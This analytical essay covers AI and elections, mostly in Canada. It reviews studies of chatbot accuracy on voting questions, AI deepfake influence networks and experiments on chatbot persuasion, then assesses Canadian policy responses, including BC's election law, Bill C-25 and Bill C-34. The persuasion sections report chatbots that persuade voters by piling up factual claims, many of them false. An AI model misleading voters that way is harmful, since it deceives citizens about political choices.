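In an early test for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), experts asked five AI models basic questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. The experts rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, Fortune (2024) reported.

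By 2026 the better chatbots were much more reliable. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. In June they asked each chatbot 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. They also asked five leading questions per state that contained false or misleading claims.

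In English, 29% of the practical answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Most of these had the main point right but left out something useful, such as a deadline. About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave full and accurate answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Across all six models, the share of full and accurate answers was 55% in Spanish, compared with 71% in English.

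The chatbots did far better with the leading questions. They usually refuted the false claims in them, and no chatbot endorsed more than 4% of those claims. So in 2026 a chatbot was more reliable at rejecting a conspiracy theory about voting machines than at telling a voter which identification to bring.

The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where mistakes were more likely, and asked each question only once. Their questions and scoring also differed from those of Angwin's team, so the 2024 and 2026 results can't be compared exactly. Still, more people are probably being exposed to the remaining errors. De la Fuente and colleagues report that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI summaries of search results.

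### Have people overestimated the effect on elections?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that in 2024, politicians who lied and broke democratic norms mattered much more than AI did. They expect the main reasons for this to hold in future elections.

In Simon and Altay's argument about pollution, a flood of AI-made falsehoods could damage an election only if AI helped people produce falsehoods more than it helped them produce reliable information, the falsehoods reached voters, and they affected the voters who saw them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the other two.

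They see attention as the main bottleneck. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they trust. The small group who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out, and they could already find plenty online before generative AI. Even people who see a message seldom change their minds. In one experiment, 1.7 million American voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

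The record of Russian operations up to 2024 mostly supports the view that generative AI adds little to the reach of disinformation. German intelligence found that Doppelganger, a Russian network that used AI to write articles for 700 fake websites, got only 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024. A deepfake accusing the US vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abuse spread widely, but only after influential American commentators picked it up.

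Two networks aimed at Canadians in 2026 did attract viewers. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) identified 20 YouTube channels, with nearly 40 million views in total, that posed as Albertan and promoted the province's secession and annexation by the United States. The channels used AI avatars and voices but also paid human actors, who often mispronounced words or misunderstood the politics they were discussing. AI made the videos easier to mass-produce, although human actors could clearly do some of the same work.

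The second network depended much more on AI. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026) identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used real influencers' faces with artificial voices and lips altered to match new scripts. From 7 August to early November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos about the trade war between Canada and the United States and other divisive subjects. The videos got 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 each. Some dealt with the Alberta referendum, the elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms (Serapio, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation*, 2026). Cole Bennett, a political influencer, learned from his followers that videos showed him saying things he had never said. The researchers think someone outside North America runs the network, but they don't know who or why.

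These cases weaken Simon and Altay's point about reach but not their point about persuasion. A view may be a few seconds of a video that TikTok played automatically, and nobody has shown that either network changed a vote.

Tenove, Simon and Altay all doubt that AI decided the elections of 2024, and all warn against alarm. Their main difference is over what counts as harm. Simon and Altay mainly ask whether AI changes what voters think and do. Tenove and his co-authors also count harm to people even if no vote changes, such as the woman whose face someone puts on a pornographic image, or Bennett's followers when they can't tell which videos are his.

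Harassment shows the disagreement best. Simon and Altay list attacks on politicians and journalists among the serious threats from which talk of AI may distract people. McKay and Tenove's team counts sexual deepfakes as such an attack. Both positions have some merit. People who worry only about a fake video swinging an election may well overlook harassment. But AI is also one of the tools that harassers use, and people who set it aside as a distraction may overlook that. The two sides disagree more directly about pollution, since Simon and Altay say they do not find the flooding argument particularly convincing.

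### Why Tenove warns against alarm

In the first of their key recommendations, McKay and Tenove's team warn governments and others not to overstate the danger, because doing so can undermine the legitimacy of elections and discourage participation. Tenove said in the interview that people who believe deepfakes or disinformation are widespread are more likely to distrust the whole information system, including the news media, and "maybe even" democratic institutions and election results.

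Several experiments support parts of this. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to feel unsure than to be fooled, and those who felt unsure trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested warnings in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings did not help people spot fakes but made them more likely to dismiss real videos. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), found that alarmist accounts of disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy.

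There is good evidence that warnings can make people doubt genuine material, because the researchers decided at random who saw a warning. The evidence for a lasting loss of trust in news or elections is weaker, because participants answered survey questions soon after reading or watching something, and outside a study they would hear many other things about AI and politics. The evidence that alarm discourages participation is weakest, since none of these experiments measured turnout.

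As another reason for caution, Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people are generally good at telling true news from false but are too sceptical of true news. If so, a general message to trust less could make a typical reader's judgement worse. The analysis does not show what caused the excess scepticism, so it can't prove that alarm about AI contributed.

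Politicians can also exploit doubt about what is real. In 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) discussed this kind of denial. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend".

Officials can still warn the public about a particular fake. A message such as "Ignore the recording of this candidate, it is false" gives voters something they can use. Tenove has good reason to worry about general warnings such as "You can no longer believe what you hear", which give voters nothing they can use.

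### Chatbots that argue with voters

In their 2024 article, Ibañez, McKay and Tenove wrote that it was not clear whether AI-generated material was significantly more persuasive than other material. It is now clear that conversational chatbots can be very persuasive.

In December 2025, David Rand and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that they had run in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant rated the candidates, talked for a few minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then rated the candidates again. In the United States, a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

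The effects in Canada were larger. The researchers recruited 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, and the chatbots argued for either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. People moved about ten points towards the candidate they liked less when a chatbot supported him.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, contrast the American results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is suggestive, but the American results are changes in how warmly participants rated candidates, and the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and they had agreed to talk to it. Still, about a third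 of the American effect remained a month later.

Chatbots have since beaten very good human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the British policy issues, got paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes, but they still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points less than the AI did.

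The reason seems to be quantity. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

This fits the 2024 argument about cost well, because the AI's advantage came from saying more, faster, rather than from a new form of manipulation. But calling AI a cheaper version of an old threat doesn't fully describe it, because no campaign could send a champion debater to every undecided voter, and a chatbot could let it come close if the voters were willing to talk.

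Simon and Altay's doubts still apply to that last condition. They pointed out that researchers had paid people to talk to the AI, and that campaigns find it expensive to get voters' attention. Those doubts will matter less if people are already asking chatbots about politics. Recent evidence also suggests that AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg's team found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

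Persuasion can also add to pollution. In a related study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, researchers found that chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Rand's explanation was that a chatbot that has to make many factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones. In the three-country experiments, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

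### From "manageable" to "a major challenge"

Before the 2025 federal election, Canada's intelligence agency judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the integrity of the vote. It put the chance at roughly 10–30%, although its own chart defines "very unlikely" as 10–24%. The numbers are based on analysts' judgement rather than a statistical model. Even a 10% chance of so serious an outcome would be worrying. A single election can't show whether the estimate was right. The agency expected the threat to grow in later elections.

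Tenove's wording has become stronger since 2024. In *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, Tenove, McKay and Tworek still say that AI has not decisively changed an election outcome, but they now think experiments and real cases suggest it is "likely to be a major challenge for democracy in Canada and globally". They list the same three harmful uses of AI as before.

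They have not reversed their position, because a major challenge can still be manageable. The persuasion experiments justify the stronger wording better than the deepfakes do. Most deepfakes were recognisable versions of older tricks, and people who noticed them could expose them. When a chatbot talks privately with one voter, there is much less for anyone else to notice or correct.

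## Which rules does he propose, and would they work?

Tenove was proposing rules for social media platforms well before generative AI became an election issue. *Poisoning Democracy* (Tenove, Tworek and McKelvey, 2018), a report for the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, dealt with "harmful speech". The term covers communication that is abusive, threatening or denigrating, or that incites violence, and so may keep people from participating fully in politics.

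Canadian law already covered the worst content, including threats, criminal harassment and hate propaganda. But legal action tends to be costly and hard to enforce, and it can't keep up with the volume of posts. In practice, foreign companies decided what Canadians could post and see, with little public input.

The authors wanted a government task force to apply existing laws better, and they wanted platforms to give the public and researchers more information about harmful speech. Their most distinctive proposal was a Moderation Standards Council, modelled on the body that handles complaints about Canadian private broadcasters. It would help companies write codes of conduct, and users could appeal to it if they thought a platform had treated them unfairly. The council would not moderate discussions itself, they explained in Policy Options. They also proposed an "election contact group" through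 which companies and others could quickly share information about threats to a vote.

Much of this depended on companies cooperating, which the authors argued was in the companies' business interest. By 2024, Tenove and a partly different group of co-authors were relying much more on the state.

### What the 2024 report recommends

In *Harmful Hallucinations*, McKay and colleagues say rules should target particular kinds of harmful content, whether or not AI made it. A false voting date does the same damage whether someone types it or a cloned voice reads it out, and an AI-made parody may do no damage. They would start with deepfakes that harass or intimidate candidates and synthetic content that misinforms people about how to vote.

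They want clearer and stronger penalties for people who break the rules. Penalties may deter future offenders, and they also reassure the public that election law still works. That reassurance fits the authors' warning against alarm, since a voter who hears about a fake has less reason to despair if they also hear that someone was fined for it.

They also want governments to regulate AI and social media companies according to risk, focusing on the most harmful uses, while protecting fundamental rights. Other proposals would strengthen sources of reliable information. Governments would fund research and media literacy, and help election agencies and news outlets publish corrections that people see. Agencies would rehearse their responses to the most dangerous situations, such as a fake recording of a candidate's private remarks released just before voting day.

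Tenove and his co-authors say voluntary pledges "lack teeth" because a company or party that breaks one faces no penalty. Violations may also go unnoticed, because journalists and researchers often can't get the data they need to check for them, and some are not independent enough of the companies.

A watermark is a signal built into AI output so that software can recognise it later. The authors think the technology is worth developing, but they expect governments to struggle to standardise and enforce it across borders, and skilled users to evade it. People who aren't trying to deceive anyone are the most likely to leave the watermark in place. A watermark also shows only where an image came from, and the authors think an image's origin should not decide how the law treats it.

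In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Tworek also proposed that democracies set up a joint task force to stop people from earning money through disinformation. It could learn from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. This could work on people who spread falsehoods for profit, but it would have little effect on a foreign government.

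### Labels, bans and regulation of AI systems

In *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, Tenove and colleagues use a "multiple-streams framework" to judge what Canada might adopt. The American political scientist John Kingdon developed this framework in the 1980s to explain why governments act on some problems and ignore others. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists work out possible solutions. The politics stream includes elections, party interests and the public mood. Governments are most likely to act when all three streams come together, which often happens only briefly.

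Tenove and his co-authors sort the possible solutions to the three harmful uses of AI into disclosure measures, content prohibitions and takedowns, and comprehensive regulation of AI systems.

Disclosure measures, such as labels on AI-made videos, show people what they are looking at or who is behind it. They restrict speech least because they leave the content up. But whoever forged the Slovak recording would not have labelled it, and a label on a sexualised image does little for the woman it depicts.

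Prohibitions and takedowns deal with the content itself. A takedown can work before anyone knows who posted the material, but someone has to decide what is false, and copies may already be circulating. A prohibition without a takedown power works more slowly because investigators have to find the culprit first.

Comprehensive regulation puts duties on the companies that build and run AI systems before anyone misuses those systems. It is probably the only one of these approaches that could do much about a chatbot arguing privately with a voter. It is also the hardest for legislators, who have to write rules for a technology that changes faster than they can pass laws.

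Tenove and his co-authors conclude that no single policy would make people properly accountable for harm done with AI, and that Canada needs a "governance ecosystem". The Slovak case supports this conclusion, because a country dealing with a recording like that would need an agency able to get it removed, news outlets able to rebut it in time, and investigators able to trace it.

They think some disclosure and content rules are politically feasible in the near term, but that comprehensive regulation is unlikely unless the political context changes significantly. If they are right, Canada will probably get rules suited to fake videos before it gets any suited to persuasive chatbots.

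### British Columbia's 2024 election

British Columbia had already adopted several of these measures before its October 2024 provincial election. Ibañez, McKay and Tenove assessed them in their Policy Options article during the campaign. None of the measures focuses on AI, which fits their view that the harm should matter more than the tool.

The Election Amendment Act of 2023 lets Elections BC, the provincial election agency, act against false information about the voting process and clear misrepresentations of candidates, such as a false claim that one has been charged with a crime. The agency can require platforms and media organisations to stop transmitting the material. If they don't do enough, it can impose fines or pursue prosecution. For example, if someone used a cloned voice to tell voters in Vancouver that the polls had moved to Monday, Elections BC could require the platform carrying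 the recording to stop transmitting it.

The parties also agreed to a voluntary code of practice, which they developed with Elections BC and the province's privacy commissioner. They promised not to mislead the public by impersonating politicians or by passing off AI-made content as human work.

The Intimate Images Protection Act, the relevant law for sexualised deepfakes, makes it easier for people to seek damages or demand a takedown when someone shares intimate images of them without consent. A government unit also offers victims legal and psychological support. The law was not written for elections, and the authors left open whether its remedies would work during a campaign.

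British Columbia's longest record is on privacy, and it is not encouraging. Provincial law requires parties to get people's consent before collecting their personal information, which federal law did not. Yet the provincial privacy commissioner found in 2019 that parties were generally collecting too much information without proper consent, sometimes through data brokers. In the new code, parties again promise to get consent, and they also promise to explain the models they use to predict how people will vote. Explaining the models makes targeted manipulation easier to notice, but the parties had already failed to follow a binding law on privacy.

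Voters, like Tenove and his co-authors, had doubts about voluntary promises. The researchers and the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, surveyed 1,005 adults in the province shortly before the official campaign.

| Survey question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expected a voluntary code on the misuse of AI to be very or somewhat effective | 34.7% |
| Expected laws enforced by a body such as Elections BC to be very or somewhat effective | 63% |
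| Were significantly concerned that AI would produce more convincing election misinformation | 66.8% |
| Found it unacceptable to make deepfakes that misrepresent a political opponent | 85.1% |
| Found it unacceptable to make intimate or sexualised deepfakes of a political opponent | 85.4% |

The respondents came from a commercial panel, so they were not a random sample, though the gap between the first two figures is too wide to be chance. The survey measured what people expected of the rules, not how well the rules worked. When the article appeared, the authors said it remained to be seen whether and how Elections BC would use its new powers. A law that voters trust still has some value if one of its aims is to reassure them, but that trust won't last if the agency never uses the law or uses it badly.

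### Rehearsing a takedown

Tworek and Tenove led an exercise in Vancouver in September 2025 to explore what it might be like to use such powers. In *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues describe two sessions set in a fictional country, Cascadia, whose election agency could for the first time order platforms to remove disinformation and incitement to violence. Participants played government officials, civil society groups, academics, technology companies and "nefarious influencers", including a teenager willing to spread disinformation for money.

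The organisers first told participants that deepfakes disparaging candidates, including some sexualised ones, had appeared online but that few people had seen them. Participants had to decide whether the agency should order them taken down. Later in the scenario, just before the vote, an anti-government streamer asked followers to use AI to make material claiming that the ballot-counting machines were defective.

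Both groups rated the voting-machine campaign as the greater threat, because it came so late and attacked trust in the count. It would also be harder to remove legitimately, because an election agency that deletes accusations against its own machines looks like it is hiding something.

Participants worried about what might happen after a takedown. One civil society group could not decide whether to demand action against deepfakes that might not meet the legal threshold. A group of academics debated whether exposing harmful content would give it a larger audience. Everyone had to act without knowing who had made the material or how far it would spread.

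The organisers surveyed participants before and after, 14 people in one session and 13 in the other. The CSDI page lists combined support for takedown powers as rising from 4.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but those scores appear to be swapped with the ones for the role of academics. The separate scores for each group imply a rise from about 3.6 to 3.8. A change that small means very little with so few people, all of them at a conference on technology and democracy. The discussions are more useful because they show that even people who favour takedown powers found it hard to say when to use them.

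### The free-expression objection

Critics of such powers fear that officials who can remove false claims could also remove true but awkward ones, and that they would be most tempted to do so during a campaign. They also worry, as critics of Germany's NetzDG did, that fines will push companies to delete lawful posts. In their view, courts should decide which speech is illegal under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and governments should not bypass the courts by giving that decision to regulators or platforms.

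In *Poisoning Democracy*, Tenove and colleagues reply that harmful speech also silences people. They quote Diane Abbott, Britain's first Black woman MP, who received more than 8,000 abusive messages on Twitter in the first half of 2017 and said that online abuse was "limiting everyone else's free speech". The Canadian candidates who stopped discussing subjects that drew attacks are another example. They add that companies already restrict speech under their own rules, so a government that does nothing leaves those companies in charge. A council with an appeals process would at least give users a place to complain.

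The reply works well for threats and false voting instructions, where the law can define the offence precisely and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to break it. It is less convincing for harmful speech as a whole. The authors count some legal speech as harmful and decline to give one fixed definition, because they think the meaning depends on context and public discussion. That is reasonable for a research report, but someone who might be fined needs to know in advance what is forbidden. The point about companies also supports transparency and appeals more than it supports removing more posts.

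The 2024 recommendations partly address this difficulty by focusing on narrower kinds of content. British Columbia's law does too, which helps because a claim that a candidate faces criminal charges is much easier to check than a claim that the candidate is corrupt.

### Federal law in December 2026

Ibañez, McKay and Tenove argued that only the federal government, not British Columbia, could directly regulate platforms, and that bills then before Parliament needed improvement. One of these, the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated AI systems more broadly, died at the same time.

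Parliament has since passed a narrower law on elections, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026). Introduced as Bill C-25, it received royal assent on 18 June 2026. It bans creating or distributing, with intent to mislead, a realistic imitation of the voice or image of a candidate, party leader or other electoral figure, but allows parody and satire. The old law applied only to people who falsely presented themselves or someone else as, for instance, a candidate. *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* (2026) explains that the old law did not cover a person who altered a party leader's voice or image to make the leader appear to say something.

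C-25 also bans people from spreading information about the voting process that they know is false, if they intend to disrupt an election or affect its result. According to the Government of Canada's backgrounder on the bill, the rules apply to acts committed abroad, and the maximum administrative penalty rises from $1,500 to $25,000 for individuals and from $5,000 to $100,000 for organisations. Federal parties have to protect the personal data they hold, tell people about serious breaches and stop selling the data.

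This is close to what the 2024 report recommended on deception, and the exception for honest mistakes partly answers the free-expression objection. But cases from recent elections show gaps in C-25. The backgrounder lists no power to order a platform to remove a false post, which Elections BC has, so the new offences will do little while the culprit is unknown. The deepfake ban doesn't cover sexualised images that nobody mistakes for real ones. It apparently also doesn't cover the videos that make Canadian influencers appear to say things they never said, because influencers are not electoral figures. A chatbot that gives the wrong voting date would not meet the requirement of intent to disrupt.

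No general election has tested the law. The chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, told MPs on 26 November that Elections Canada was still explaining the new rules to parties. He also said that neither the agency nor its security partners had found evidence of a coordinated disinformation campaign that affected the running of the 2025 election.

The Government of Canada (2026) introduced a second bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and make social media and AI chatbot services responsible for addressing harmful content. The bill covers the same seven categories of content as the Online Harms Act, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*. These include intimate images shared without consent, so the bill would help candidates targeted by sexualised deepfakes, but they do not include election disinformation. Social media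 services would also have to label AI-made or altered audio and images that people could mistake for real ones, according to privacylawyer.ca (2026).

As of 5 December, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which planned to consider amendments in the new year. Much of the argument is about a ban on accounts for children under 16, but some is about free expression. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate speech. The bill requires platforms only to address hate speech in their safety plans, not to remove it, but critics fear that the threat of large fines will make companies remove too much content.

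The federal government has not revived broader AI regulation. Its 2026 national AI strategy leaves stronger rules for later. *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, an article reposted by Unpublished, compares the strategy unfavourably with the old AI bill, which had many flaws but set clear requirements for companies. Federal law has therefore developed much as Tenove, McKay and Tworek thought feasible, with a content ban in force, labels under discussion and no comprehensive AI law.

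Perrault wants Parliament to go further on disclosure. He told MPs on 3 November that voters looking for candidates' names or a place to vote are now more likely to ask an AI agent than to visit the Elections Canada website, according to The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI’s influence on voters* (2026). In Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer before the Standing Committee* (2026), he asks for labels on synthetic content in electoral communications and a rule that chatbots point to official sources when people ask how to vote. He also wants parties, candidates and other campaigners to identify themselves in all their electoral communications, which the law now requires only in advertising.

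The rule for chatbots looks the most useful of these, because it would apply to a few large companies that regulators can identify and would give voters a way to catch a wrong date. It would do less about a chatbot that argues for a candidate. Perrault suggested that Parliament consider whether chatbots should also have to refer people who ask about political positions to party platforms. A voter who followed the link could compare the chatbot's claims with what the party had promised.
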